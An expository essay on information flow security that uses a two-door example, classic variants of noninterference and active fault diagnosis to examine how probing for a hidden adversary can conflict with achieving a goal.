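# Probing for a hidden adversary: when finding out conflicts with achieving the goal

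## The problem and a small example

A hidden adversary is an opponent whose activity an agent cannot observe directly. Computer security has many of them. An intruder inside a company's network usually cannot tell whether the administrators have noticed the break-in and set a trap, and the administrators often cannot tell whether anyone has broken in. Each side has to act on what it sees, which may look the same whether or not the other side has done anything.

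This matters when the agent's best plan depends on the answer. Suppose one plan works only if the opponent has stayed idle, and another works only if the opponent has acted. The agent would like to find out which is the case before choosing. Sometimes it can, but only by taking an action that serves no other purpose, such as sending a test message. Such an action is called a diagnostic action, or probe. But a probe can also change the situation so that neither plan is still possible, which leaves the agent with an answer it can't use.

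### Two remarks about noninterference

Wojciech Jamroga and Masoud Tabatabaei (2016) stated this conflict in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity*, in a short remark on someone else's definition. Their paper belongs to information flow security, the study of what one party can learn about another from the behaviour of a system they share. The field calls the observer Low and the party whose activity Low might detect is called High, after low and high security clearances. The field's best-known property is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). It means roughly that nothing High does changes what Low sees. Noninterference has kept that status for over four decades, even though *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) points out that the security requirements of realistic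 systems typically violate it.

Jamroga and Tabatabaei make two remarks right after restating the definition. Tabatabaei repeats them almost word for word in his doctoral thesis, *Games and Strategies in Analysis of Security Properties* (2016).

Noninterference concerns only the flow of information. A system fails if Low can detect any activity of High, whatever the activity was and whatever Low could do with the knowledge. Real observers mostly want information for a purpose, such as submitting a better bid in an auction or getting into somebody's bank account.

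The second remark is about how Low gets the information. Low may have to carry out a sequence of actions solely to find out whether High was active. This is no complication for an observer who only wants knowledge, but if the observer has a further goal, these actions compete with it. Low needs more information to build a better strategy, but to acquire it, in Tabatabaei's words, "they may have to depart from the successful strategy".

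The second remark depends on the first, because a probe can interfere with Low's goal only if Low has a goal beyond knowing. But it adds a different kind of harmless leak. The first remark covers facts that would be useless to Low even if probing for them did not interfere with its goal, while the second covers facts that would be very useful if Low could learn them without interfering with its goal enough to cancel the benefit. Someone could accept that security should ignore the first kind and still worry about the second, because Low may one day find a probe that interferes less.

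The main worked example in Tabatabaei's thesis comes from telephone banking. An intruder wants to access a customer's account, and the bank accepts the maiden name of the customer's mother as proof of identity. The customer writes about her mother on her blog, and the intruder reads the blog and then logs in. Reading the blog is a diagnostic action, but it doesn't prevent the intruder from logging in afterwards. Showing the conflict in the second remark requires an example where probing can interfere with achieving the goal.

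### Two doors and a probe

Low faces two doors, A and B. Before Low moves, High either arms the system or stays idle, and Low cannot see which. Door A leads to Low's goal if High stayed idle, and door B does if High armed the system. The other door leads to failure. Low can also probe, which shows "quiet" if High stayed idle and "alarm" if High armed the system. In version 1 of the example, the probe does not affect the doors, while in version 2 it locks both permanently.

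A transition system is the standard way to write this down. It consists of states, the actions that lead from one state to another, and what each party observes in each state. A state describes everything that affects what can happen next, and an observation is the part of the state that a given party sees. Goguen and Meseguer used a machine of this kind, with one function that gives the next state for any combination of state, user and command, and another that gives the output each user sees in a state. Tabatabaei uses nearly the same machine.

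The doors need six states. The system starts in Idle, and each cell under an action names the state that follows it.

| State | What Low sees | High arms | Low opens A | Low opens B | Low probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | "ready" | Armed | Goal | Fail | Quiet |
| Armed | "ready" | Armed | Fail | Goal | Alarm |
| Quiet (version 1) | "quiet" | Quiet | Goal | Fail | Quiet |
| Alarm (version 1) | "alarm" | Alarm | Fail | Goal | Alarm |
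| Quiet (version 2) | "quiet" | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
| Alarm (version 2) | "alarm" | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Goal | "over" | Goal | Goal | Goal | Goal |
| Fail | "over" | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Suppose High arms, Low probes, and Low then tries to open door B. In version 1 the system goes from Idle to Armed to Alarm to Goal, and Low sees "ready", then "alarm", then "over". In version 2 door B is locked, so the system stays in Alarm after the last step.

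The table has no empty cells because, in Goguen and Meseguer's kind of model, every action is available to every user in every state. An action that makes no sense in a state leaves it unchanged. Users observe states, not actions, so Low sees only what the system looks like after High arms it, and Armed looks just like Idle.

Goal and Fail also look the same to Low, which sees "over" in either case. This is a little artificial, since someone who opens a door can normally tell whether they got through, but it makes the probe Low's only source of information about High. Otherwise, Low could also find out whether High had armed by opening A and seeing the result. Low succeeds by reaching Goal, even if it doesn't know that it has.

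The example makes two assumptions about timing. The first is that High's actions have no effect once Low has moved, as the "High arms" column shows. If High could still arm after a probe had come back "quiet", the result might be out of date by the time Low reached for the door, which is a real but separate difficulty. The second is that Low always gets a turn, which the table cannot show. The model has no clock and lets the two sides act in any order, so taken literally it allows a run in which High keeps arming forever and Low never acts. No plan of Low's could succeed in that run, for a reason unrelated to probing.

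### Strategies and goals

A strategy is a rule that picks the agent's next action from what it has observed so far. The rule must pick the same action in situations that look the same to the agent. Even if Low knows the whole table, it cannot follow "open A in Idle and B in Armed", because it sees "ready" in both states. It can follow "open A after quiet and B after alarm", but only after probing.

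Tabatabaei distinguishes positional strategies, which use only the current observation, from strategies with perfect recall, which use the whole sequence of observations. The distinction makes no difference for the doors, since Low's current observation already tells it everything its memory could. His definition of perfect recall drops repeated observations, so "ready" followed by another "ready" counts as one "ready". This matters because if Low could count the repeats, it would notice that something had happened when High armed, and it would not need a probe.

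Ignoring pointless extra probes, Low has six strategies. It can open A or B immediately, which gives two. The other four are to probe first and choose a door for each of the two possible results.

In this framework, a goal is the set of runs (infinite sequences of states) that count as success. Tabatabaei singles out two common kinds. A reachability goal requires the run to eventually reach a target state, and a safety goal requires it to stay within a set of safe states. Low has the reachability goal of arriving at the state Goal. If High wants to keep Low out, High has the safety goal that the system never enters Goal.

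A surely winning strategy achieves the goal in every run consistent with it, whatever the opponent does. Low has such a strategy in version 1, which is to probe and then open the door that fits the result, but has none in version 2. A strategy that fails only if High does one unlikely thing is not surely winning. The model has no probabilities, so Low cannot argue that High probably hasn't armed.

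### The tiger problem

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an agent facing two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. If the agent doesn't know where the tiger is, opening a door gives an average reward of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so listening is clearly better.

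With one decision left, the agent should open a door only if its probability p of picking the right one exceeds 0.9, because opening is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) and listening is worth −1. Starting from even odds, listening once raises p only to 0.85. Listening twice with the same result raises it to about 0.97, which is above the threshold.

Chance puts the tiger behind a door, and the tiger has no stake in what the agent knows, so it is not an adversary. Listening leaves the tiger and both doors where they were. The tiger problem therefore resembles version 1 with a small fee and a noisy answer, and the agent can decide whether to listen by comparing the fee with what the answer is worth. In version 2, however, the probe changes the state of the world so that no door leads anywhere.

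Kaelbling and colleagues also draw no line in their framework between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and a robot that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end. This seems right, and it means that a pure probe, which only gathers information, is an idealisation. Most real probes probably also help or hinder the agent's goal a little. The idealisation is still useful for the doors, because any loss that follows from a pure probe is due to gathering the information.

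### Who plays Low

The names Low and High indicate only who observes whom. In some papers the adversary is Low, and in others it is High.

In the banking case, Low is the intruder and High is a legitimate customer. In the door example, Low might be a burglar with two ways into a building, and High an owner who may have switched on a security system that blocks the usual way in and unlocks a fire exit. The burglar would like to know whether the system is on. To the owner, any flow of information from High to Low is a leak.

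Weerakkody, Sinopoli and colleagues (2016), in *Information Flow for Security in Control Systems*, assign the roles the other way round. They study computer-controlled physical systems in which an attacker may tamper with the commands or the sensor readings. The attacker's inputs are the High side, the defender's control inputs are the Low side, and the sensor readings are what Low sees. An attack that leaves those readings unchanged satisfies noninterference, which means the defender cannot detect it, so the defender wants information to flow from High to Low. Weerakkody and colleagues distinguish passive detection, in which the defender uses the information already available to judge whether the system is under attack, from active detection, in which the defender changes the control inputs or the system itself to reveal an attack. Active detection corresponds to probing, although a changed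 control input usually still controls the physical system too.

The doors example also fits this reading, with Low as the operator of a plant. Door A is the normal operating procedure, which works if nobody has tampered with anything, and door B is a recovery procedure, which works only if somebody has. The probe is a diagnostic test. In version 1, the operator runs the test and then the right procedure. In version 2, the test takes the plant out of service, so the operator can no longer run either procedure.

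Low faces the same difficulty in both readings because the table is the same, but whether an outsider should welcome it depends on who Low is. If Low is a burglar, a probe that ruins the burglar's plan protects the owner, who might reasonably build it in on purpose. If Low is the operator, the same probe is a defect in the plant's defences, and the attacker benefits from it without doing anything.

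## What noninterference forbids, and why use does not matter to it

Noninterference compares two runs of the same system. Take any finite sequence of actions by High and Low, in any order, and call it w. Then delete all of High's actions from w. This deletion is the purge, and purge(w) is the sequence that remains. Finally, write see(w) for what Low observes at the end of w. In the definition that Goguen and Meseguer gave in 1982, High does not interfere with Low if

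see(w) = see(purge(w)) for every finite sequence w.

An analyst can apply the same test to any two groups of users, or purge a set of commands instead of a group of users. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that does not exist at the start. If the commands that create, write, modify and delete the file do not interfere with some user, the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done to it.

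Noninterference restricts only High's effect on what Low sees, so High may watch everything Low does. Goguen and Meseguer call a group of users invisible if its members can see others but nobody outside the group can see them. A military system with levels such as unclassified, secret and top secret is secure in their sense if, for every level, the users at or above it are invisible to the users below.

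Comparing only the last observation is enough because w ranges over all sequences, including the beginnings of longer ones, so anything Low observes partway through a run is also the last observation of a shorter run. If the condition holds, Low's whole history of observations is the same with and without High's actions, apart from repeats. Repeats matter only if Low can tell how long each observation lasts. In *The Complexity of Synchronous Notions of Information Flow Security*, Cassez, van der Meyden and Zhang (2014) give every agent a view of a global clock so that their definitions cover attacks based on timing. Earlier work mostly dealt with systems that have no shared clock.

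### The verdict on the two doors

Let w be "High arms, Low probes". The system goes from Idle to Armed to Alarm, and Low sees "alarm". Purging w leaves "Low probes", which takes the system from Idle to Quiet, and Low sees "quiet". The two observations differ, so High interferes with Low. Versions 1 and 2 of the example differ only in what the doors do after a probe. This calculation doesn't depend on the doors, so both versions violate noninterference.

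Without the probe, the two versions would be the same system. It would satisfy noninterference because Low would see "ready" until it opened a door and "over" afterwards, whether or not High had armed. But which door leads to the goal would still depend on High's choice. High can therefore determine whether Low succeeds without violating noninterference, which covers only what Low sees.

Suppose instead that there is no probe but Low can see whether it got through the door. This system also violates noninterference, because opening a door shows Low whether High armed. Low finds out only after making the one choice that the knowledge could have improved, but noninterference forbids the leak even though it can't help Low get through the doors.

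### What "every sequence" covers

A single sequence is enough to show that a system violates noninterference, even if Low has no reason to run it. In version 2, a Low that wants to reach its goal should never probe, since the probe locks both doors, but the sequence "High arms, Low probes" still shows that version 2 violates noninterference. Restricting w to the sequences that a sensible Low might run would require knowing what Low wants, and the definition uses only the transition system, the division of users into High and Low, and Low's observations.

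No change to what happens after Low sees "alarm" can therefore make the system satisfy noninterference. The designer could lock the doors, remove them, or end the run at that point, and Low would still have seen "alarm" where it would otherwise have seen "quiet".

The two remarks in *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* follow from how noninterference is defined. The definition contains no goals, so it does not account for what Low could do with its knowledge. It also does not account for the harm diagnostic actions could do to Low's plans, because w includes sequences that ruin those plans.

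Goguen and Meseguer thought that purposes were relevant to security. They describe a process that starts with finding out what a particular community needs and should end with the users satisfied that the system is secure enough for their purposes. These needs become a policy, a list of statements about who must not interfere with whom. Purposes therefore affect which statements go on the list, but not the test of whether a system satisfies them. Jamroga and Tabatabaei object that the distinction between harmful and harmless leaks must then come from outside the analysis, when the analysis could derive it from what the attacker is able to do.

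### Checking states instead of runs

Even the small door system has infinitely many action sequences, because High can arm repeatedly, so nobody can test them all. Mardziel (2007) explains that the usual solution is to use an unwinding theorem to replace the condition on whole runs with conditions on single steps, which are much easier to check.

The version that Jamroga and Tabatabaei use sorts the states into classes and calls two states equivalent if they are in the same class. The classes must meet three conditions:

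- Output consistency: equivalent states look the same to Low.
- Step consistency: if Low takes the same action in two equivalent states, the resulting states are equivalent.
- Local respect: an action of High's leads to a state equivalent to the one before it.

A system satisfies noninterference exactly when such a sorting exists. The conditions are enough because they keep the runs on w and purge(w) in equivalent states when both start from the same state. When High acts, only the run on w moves, and local respect ensures that it moves to an equivalent state. When Low acts, both runs move, and step consistency keeps their states equivalent. Output consistency then guarantees that Low sees the same thing at the end of both runs.

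For the doors, local respect makes Idle and Armed equivalent, because High's arming leads from Idle to Armed. Step consistency then makes Goal and Fail equivalent, because opening A leads to Goal from Idle and to Fail from Armed. It also makes Quiet and Alarm equivalent, because probing leads to Quiet from Idle and to Alarm from Armed. Output consistency holds for Idle and Armed, which both show "ready", and for Goal and Fail, which both show "over", but it fails for Quiet and Alarm. No other sorting can avoid this, because the other two conditions require Quiet and Alarm to be equivalent. The sequence that leads to this failure, arming and then probing, also violates the original definition.

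Making the probe display "done" in both cases would repair the system, because the classes {Idle, Armed}, {Quiet, Alarm} and {Goal, Fail} would then meet all three conditions in both versions. In version 1, for example, opening A leads from Quiet to Goal and from Alarm to Fail, which are in the same class. The repair would take away Low's surely winning strategy in version 1, but Low had no such strategy in version 2. Effective information security, a later alternative to noninterference, is based on this kind of comparison.

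### What the variants hide

In Goguen and Meseguer's machine, the sequence of actions determines what Low sees. Many real systems involve chance, or choices that the model leaves open, so the same actions can lead to different observations. It is then unclear what it means for Low to see "the same" thing. In *Process Algebra and Non-interference*, Ryan and Schneider argue that this is why so many rival definitions of noninterference exist. Defining the absence of information flow requires deciding when two systems are equivalent, and computer science has several definitions of equivalence, each suited to different applications.

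An unreliable probe shows how some of the definitions differ. Suppose that before Low moves, High decides once whether to arm, and Low then probes. The table describes four probes by how often each displays "alarm".

| Probe | "Alarm" if High stayed idle | "Alarm" if High armed | Noninference | Nondeducibility | Probabilistic noninterference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | never | always | violated | violated | violated |
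| False alarms | 15% | always | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Noisy | 15% | 85% | satisfied | satisfied | violated |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Noninference, which O'Halloran proposed, prevents Low from ever being certain that High acted. For every possible run, deleting High's actions must leave another possible run that looks the same to Low. The exact probe violates this because "alarm" proves that High armed. A probe with false alarms satisfies it because any "alarm" might be false. "Quiet" still proves that High stayed idle, so a burglar who sees it can safely open door A. Noninference allows this because it protects only High's activity.

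Noninference can also be too strict. Ryan and Schneider describe a system in which Low acts, a signal then alerts High, and Low acts again. Low can deduce from its own second action that the signal occurred. But if High cannot refuse or delay the signal, High cannot use it to send Low information, and Ryan and Schneider do not count the deduction as a flow from High to Low.

Sutherland's nondeducibility hides which inputs High gave by requiring everything Low might observe to be compatible with every possible sequence of those inputs. The probe with false alarms fails because "quiet" rules out arming, while the noisy probe passes because neither display rules out anything. The first result depends on the assumption that High decides before Low moves. If High could also arm after the probe, with no effect, "quiet" would be compatible with arming and the probe with false alarms would pass.

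In *Security Models and Information Flow* (1990), McLean objected that nondeducibility is symmetric. If nothing Low observes rules out any High input, then no High input rules out anything Low might observe. He imagines a system that shows a High user the number a Low user has picked and requires the High user to pick a different one. Information flows only from Low to High, which should be harmless, but the system violates nondeducibility because the two users can never pick the same number.

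Nondeducibility also fails to stop a High user from deliberately signaling to Low. Wittbold and Johnson showed this with a system that holds a random bit, the key. In each round, High can either ask for the key or enter a bit. If High asks, it sees the key, the system keeps the same key for the next round, and Low receives an unrelated random bit. If High enters a bit, Low receives that bit XOR the key, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, and the system picks a new key. Since Low never sees the key, whatever it receives is compatible with any input from High, and nondeducibility holds. But High can ask for the key k and then enter k XOR b, where b is the bit it wants to send. Low receives (k XOR b) XOR k, which is b. High can repeat this indefinitely, sending one bit every two rounds.

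Wittbold and Johnson's remedy, nondeducibility on strategies, requires every observation Low might make to be compatible with every strategy High might use, where a strategy can depend on what High has seen so far. Their system violates this requirement because the strategy "ask for the key, then send 1" is incompatible with Low receiving 0 in the second round. Ryan and Schneider attribute the problem to High's ability to choose its input after seeing the random outcome. If High had to fix its inputs in advance, it could not use this channel. Hunt and Clark (2008) show in *Non-interference for deterministic interactive programs* that strategies make no difference for programs without randomness, which is consistent with this explanation. Strategies also make no difference to the four probes, since High sees nothing before it decides.

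Probabilistic noninterference covers changes in how often Low sees something. The noisy probe never proves anything, but if Low starts with a 50% chance that High armed, "alarm" raises it to 85%. McLean gives a more worrying case, a system with a command that prints either something High typed earlier or a random string of characters. Any printout might be random, so Low can't rule anything out, and the system satisfies generalized noninterference, McCullough's version of the property for nondeterministic systems. But if the printout is a sensible English sentence, Low can be fairly sure that High typed it.

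McLean's own flow model deals with this by comparing probabilities. Given the history of the Low part of the system, also knowing the history of the High part must not change the probability of what the Low part contains next. He warns that a statistical link is not enough for a real breach, since High must also have influenced what Low sees. For instance, a system might copy every change to a Low file into a High log before making the change. The log then predicts the file perfectly, although all the information came from Low.

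Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems*, show that many of these definitions are special cases of one idea, that an agent should be unable to rule out anything another agent might be doing or any state it might be in. The variants differ in how much Low may learn, but none depends on what Low wants, so they all treat a probe that destroys Low's plan exactly like one that leaves it intact.

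### Too strong for most systems

The usual complaint about noninterference is that hardly any useful system satisfies it. McLean thought it was too strong in general. An operating system's messages about free storage depend on what High users have saved, and its messages about busy devices depend on what those users are doing. Blocking all such messages could slow a system down more than its owners would accept, so they may prefer to allow the messages and monitor them.

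Noninterference also forbids High from sending encrypted files over a public line, because a different file produces a different ciphertext. Ryan and Schneider note that most people would still accept such a system as secure if the encryption is sound.

Encryption shows that the definition is too strict even for someone who cares only about keeping Low ignorant, because Low can't extract anything from the ciphertext. Free-storage messages, by contrast, do give Low information, and the argument for allowing them is that blocking them is too burdensome. Neither example shows that defenders should judge leaks by what a particular observer wants. A better account of what Low can work out could handle encryption, and storage messages could be listed as exceptions.

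Goguen and Meseguer already allowed exceptions. A policy can permit two groups to communicate through one channel and require noninterference for everything else. Later work on declassification develops rules for such deliberate releases of information. The complaint therefore applies mainly to noninterference as a blanket requirement. SRI, where Goguen and Meseguer developed the theory, calls it a quite successful foundation for military multilevel security.

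In 2001, the Computer Security Foundations Workshop held a panel on the question, recorded in *Non-Interference: Who Needs It?* (Ryan, McLean and colleagues, 2001). According to Price's eyewitness report, *14th Computer Security Foundations Workshop CSFW 2001*, it was the most eagerly awaited session of the meeting but was less contentious than expected. Price found the arguments of McLean, Millen and Gligor persuasive, and reports that Paul Syverson objected from the floor but drew little response. McLean, a prominent critic of the property's strictness, still argued that the field needed to understand fundamental principles like noninterference before it could analyse systems properly.

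Noninterference can also be too weak. McLean describes a system that turns a number supplied by Low into a cryptographic key for High. The designer could add an output that sends the same key to Low without violating noninterference, because High has taken no action for the purge to delete. The definition protects only High's actions, so it does not protect a secret that High did not enter. McLean fixes this by treating the program that generates the key as an input from High.

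### Reasons to ignore use anyway

If Low sees anything that varies with High's actions, High can use the variation to send Low a bit. Young derives noninterference from this observation in *Non-Interference*, a lecture at the University of Texas at Austin. Suppose that in version 2 of the door example, High is an accomplice inside the building who has agreed to arm the system if the safe is full. The burglar probes, sees "alarm", and learns that the safe is full. The probe has locked both doors, but this doesn't affect the message, because it was about the safe.

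This seems a very good reason to ignore use when High might be cooperating with Low, because the sender decides what the signal means and the system's designer cannot know which messages would be useful. The reason is much weaker when High doesn't want to help Low, as when an owner arms the building against burglars. The argument also doesn't depend on how much information gets through. High can send only one bit through the doors, since no action leads back to Idle, but the verdict would be the same for a system that let High send a million bits.

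Another argument for ignoring use is that defenders rarely know what an observer wants. Jamroga and Tabatabaei concede this about real attackers, and add that defenders often don't care what attackers want. They respond by assuming the worst, that Low wants to violate whatever goal the system was built to achieve. This assumption weakens the argument considerably, because owners usually know what they are trying to protect even if they know nothing about the attackers.

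But owners can overlook possible harms. If the owner of the building arms the system only when going out, "alarm" also means that nobody is in. A burglar who can't get through either door might still use that information to steal the owner's bicycle from the yard. An owner whose written goal was "keep burglars out of the building" would have judged the leak in version 2 harmless. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how completely the owner can list the possible harms.

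Harmless facts can also become dangerous in combination. The bank in Jamroga and Tabatabaei's example asks callers for their name, birth date, address and mother's maiden name, and no single answer is enough. They treat the maiden name of the customer's grandmother as harmless, but add in a footnote that it could endanger the customer's mother if the grandmother is maternal and the mother also banks by telephone. A noninterferent system avoids such problems within its own boundaries. None of Low's observations depend on High's actions, so no combination of them can reveal anything about those actions.

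This is a good argument against rating facts one at a time, but a weaker one against judging by use in general. An analyst can ask what Low could achieve with everything it has seen, and a strategy with perfect recall already uses all of it. Noninterference does not solve the whole problem either. Goguen and Meseguer set aside the case in which someone infers a forbidden fact from permitted ones, and their model leaves out anything users learn outside the system. Mardziel notes that two programs that each satisfy noninterference may be insecure together, and McCullough rejected his own generalized noninterference for that reason.

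The last argument is that the uses of information can change. If a bank starts asking for a grandmother's maiden name, a family history that was harmless when posted becomes a risk. In the door example, replacing the locks so that a probe no longer jams them would turn version 2 into version 1 and make an old, useless leak valuable. A verdict based on use would have to change in both cases. A system that satisfies noninterference still satisfies it after a new use appears, as long as the system itself stays the same.

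The verdict's durability is most useful when a system passes. Most systems fail, and for them the verdict shows only that some leak exists, which doesn't help the owner decide which leaks to close first.

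## How an agent detects hidden activity by experiment

A system violates noninterference if even one sequence of actions makes Low's observations depend on High. To learn anything from that dependence, Low has to carry out such a sequence and interpret what it sees. It can do so by keeping a set of all the states the system might be in and updating it after every step.

After acting, Low updates the set by replacing each state with the one the action leads to, and then removing the states that don't match what it sees. If High can act unnoticed, Low must also add every state that High could have brought about. In the door example, the set starts as {Idle, Armed} because both states show "ready". Probing changes it to {Quiet, Alarm}, and Low then removes the state that doesn't match the display.

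Removing states can only improve Low's knowledge, but replacing them can lose information, because an action may lead from two different states to the same one. Low can then no longer learn which of the two was the true state, so the order of experiments matters.

### Moore's machine

Edward Moore analysed such experiments in *Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines* (1956), and Calude and Calude (2002) restate his main example in *Automata*. The experimenter knows how a machine works but not which state it starts in. The machine accepts two inputs, 0 and 1, and has an output, represented here by a lamp.

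| State | Lamp | State after input 0 | State after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

A distinguishing sequence is a series of inputs that makes the lamp behave differently for every possible starting state, so one run identifies that state. Moore's machine has none, even though an experimenter can tell any two of its states apart. The lamp immediately separates state 4 from the others. Input 0 turns the lamp on from state 1 but not from state 2, and input 1 turns it on from state 3 but not from state 1 or 2.

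These tests interfere with each other, because the first input of either one removes information the other needs. If the lamp is off at the start, the machine may be in state 1, 2 or 3. Input 0 leads to state 4 from both 1 and 3, so no later input can reveal which of the two the machine started in. Input 1 leads to state 3 from both 1 and 2, so that pair cannot be told apart afterwards either.

Suppose state 1 means nobody has broken in, and states 2 and 3 result from two kinds of break-in. A defender can prove either kind, because the lamp stays off after input 0 only from state 2 and comes on after input 1 only from state 3. But no experiment can prove that nobody has broken in.

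With two copies of the machine in the same state, the defender could solve the problem by entering 0 in one and 1 in the other. An agent facing a live opponent rarely has a second copy, but it may not need one if only the current state matters. After input 0, the machine is in state 4 if the lamp is on and in state 1 if it is off. The defender then knows enough to choose the next input, but cannot fully determine the machine's earlier state, and so cannot tell whether anyone broke in.

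Calude and Calude also give versions of the machine with different outputs. In one, the lamp is on only in state 3. An experimenter can then confirm any starting state with the right test, but has to decide beforehand which state to test for. If the lamp is off, the experimenter learns nothing from input 0, and the first input 1 merges two of the three remaining possibilities.

### Controlling a system so that faults show

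Engineers face a similar problem when they look for faults in a running plant. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998) note in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems* that control in fault diagnosis had almost always meant testing or probing, where engineers send test commands and watch the response, usually offline. They propose active diagnosis, which means designing the ordinary controller so that faults show up during normal operation. Two controllers may meet every other design goal equally well, while only one of them lets engineers detect failures.

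In this model, a fault is an event that no sensor registers, so it can represent an adversary's hidden action as well as a broken part. The controller can forbid some of the events it observes, but it can force an event only by forbidding the alternatives. A system is diagnosable if there is a number k such that, k observations after any fault, every run that fits the observations contains a fault.

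*Optimal Constructions for Active Diagnosis* (Haar, Haddad and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example with three states, which can be called Normal, Hidden and Exposed. In Normal, the system produces the events a and b in any order. A fault moves it to Hidden, where it can produce any number of b's. If it produces an a there, it moves to Exposed and produces c forever. Seeing c therefore proves that a fault has occurred. The system still isn't diagnosable, because an endless series of b's fits both a healthy system and a faulty one.

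A controller can fix this by forbidding b after n b's in a row. The system must then produce an a. If a fault occurred before that a, the next event is c; otherwise, it is a or b. This reveals a fault after at most n + 2 observations: n b's, an a and a c. A controller that never allows b needs only two observations, but it forbids more of what a fault-free system might do. No controller may forbid a and b together, because the system would stop.

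Sampath and colleagues check whether a system needs such control by building a diagnoser, a machine that tracks the set of possible states and labels each one by whether a fault would have occurred on the way there. Once every state in the set has the fault label, a fault must have occurred. The labels can stay mixed forever, as in the example with an endless series of a's or an endless series of b's.

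Only the b's can leave the same fault in doubt forever. After an a, the system may be in Normal or, if a fault came before that a, in Exposed. Another a rules out that fault, because Exposed produces only c, but a new fault may have occurred just before the new a. Each a therefore leaves doubt only about a recent fault. Sampath and colleagues call a cycle of mixed sets indeterminate if the system can keep following it both with a fault and without one. They prove that a system is diagnosable exactly when its diagnoser has no indeterminate cycle.

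To construct a controller, designers first choose which behaviour is acceptable. An iterative procedure then looks for the largest part of that behaviour that is diagnosable and that a controller with a partial view can enforce. The procedure always finishes after finitely many rounds. The problem is hard because restricting a diagnosable system can make it undiagnosable, for instance by stopping it right after a fault, before anything has revealed the fault. Combining two restrictions that each work can also fail, because a faulty run that one allows may look the same as a healthy run that the other allows.

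### The three-set construction

Haar and colleagues avoid checking cycles one at a time by splitting the possible states into three sets. U contains the states the system could be in if no fault has occurred. W, the watchlist, contains the states it could be in if one of the faults now under suspicion occurred. V, the waiting room, contains states that only more recent faults could explain. When observations rule out everything on the watchlist, the controller moves the states from the waiting room to the watchlist and starts checking the newer faults.

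In the example, an infinite series of a's empties the watchlist at every second a, but an infinite series of b's never does. In general, an infinite series of observations shows whether a fault occurred if and only if W is empty infinitely often or U becomes empty at some point; an empty U proves that a fault occurred.

Designing a controller then amounts to finding a winning strategy in a game. In each round the controller chooses which events to allow, and the environment picks one of them. The controller wins if U or W is empty infinitely often. If it can win, it can do so using only the current three sets. The strategy has to work whatever the environment does, so the guarantee also holds against an opponent who times the hidden action at the worst moment for the controller.

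Each state of the original system is either in U or not, and is in V, in W or in neither, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 possibilities. A system with n states therefore needs a controller with at most 6ⁿ states, or about 60 million for a system with ten states. For the three-state example the limit is 216, but the construction produces only six states, and Haar and colleagues also give a working controller with three. The diagnoser of Sampath and colleagues has only about 3ⁿ states, but checking all its cycles takes doubly exponential time, while solving the game takes singly exponential time.

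The memory a controller needs sometimes grows exponentially with the size of the system. Haar and colleagues describe systems in which the controller must eventually forbid one of two events, and the right choice depends on what happened n steps earlier. The controller has to remember the last n events, which takes at least 2ⁿ memory states, although the system's size grows only in proportion to n. Detecting faults as fast as possible can take even more memory, at least n! states, but designers can avoid this increase by accepting up to twice the minimum delay.

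Even the minimum delay can be very long. In another family of systems, the controller can detect a fault only by forcing one particular event, but forcing it too early could halt a healthy system. The controller must first rule out the healthy states in which this would happen. Ruling out one of them makes others possible again, much as counting down from 1000 to 0111 in binary turns the lower digits back into ones. Detection takes 2ⁿ + 3 observations, which is over a million for n = 20.

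### Why planning in advance is easier

Deciding whether any controller can make a system diagnosable is EXPTIME-complete, meaning the problem can be solved in exponential time and is as hard as any other problem that can be. The three-set game provides an exponential-time algorithm.

To prove that active diagnosis is hard, Haar and colleagues start from an EXPTIME-complete game in which a player with a partial view must avoid certain forbidden positions. They turn it into a diagnosis problem by letting either a fault or a harmless hidden event happen at each forbidden position, after which the two cases look the same forever. A controller can avoid permanent doubt about whether a fault occurred only by avoiding those positions, so a fast method for active diagnosis would also solve the game quickly.

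Ibrahim, Dague and colleagues (2017) consider an easier task in *Diagnosability Planning for Controllable Discrete Event Systems*. An operator pauses a system, such as a power network after a repair, applies a fixed sequence of actions, and then lets it run freely. The operator aims to reach a set of possible states from which every later fault will be detectable.

In the paper's example, the system may start in any of five states. This set is not diagnosable, partly because a faulty run from state 2 can look like a healthy run from state 1. Action α changes the set to {3, 4, 5}, action β then changes it to {1, 3, 4}, and a second β changes it to {1, 3}, which is diagnosable. The operator narrows the possibilities without observing anything, because the actions take different states to the same state. Merging states destroyed evidence in Moore's machine, but it is useful here because the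 operator only wants to know about future faults.

Deciding whether such a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. PSPACE is contained in EXPTIME and is widely thought to be smaller. Planning is easier than active control because a plan doesn't branch, while an active controller reacts to events as the system runs and so needs a continuation for every event the environment might produce. Without observations, there is only one set of possible states to track, and recording which of n states it contains takes n bits. A plan may need up to 2ⁿ steps, but the algorithm doesn't have to store them all. It can go through the possible target sets one by one, test each for diagnosability in polynomial time, and check whether some plan reaches it.

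### A test that can cause the fault

Haar and colleagues' definition does not require a controller to keep a healthy system healthy, so the controller may remove all doubt about whether a fault has occurred by ensuring that one does.

Bertrand, Fabre and colleagues (2014) study this possibility in *Active diagnosis for probabilistic systems*, where a controller must resolve all doubt with probability one. In one of their examples, the controller can do this by forbidding either of two events, along with some uses of a third. Forbidding one of the two works only because a fault then becomes certain, while forbidding the other leaves a chance that no fault ever occurs. Bertrand and colleagues call diagnosis safe only if that chance remains.

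Deciding whether a controller can resolve all doubt with probability one is EXPTIME-complete. Adding the safety requirement, that the controller also preserve a chance of fault-free operation, makes the problem undecidable, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every system. This is surprising, because an algorithm can decide whether a controller can meet either requirement alone.
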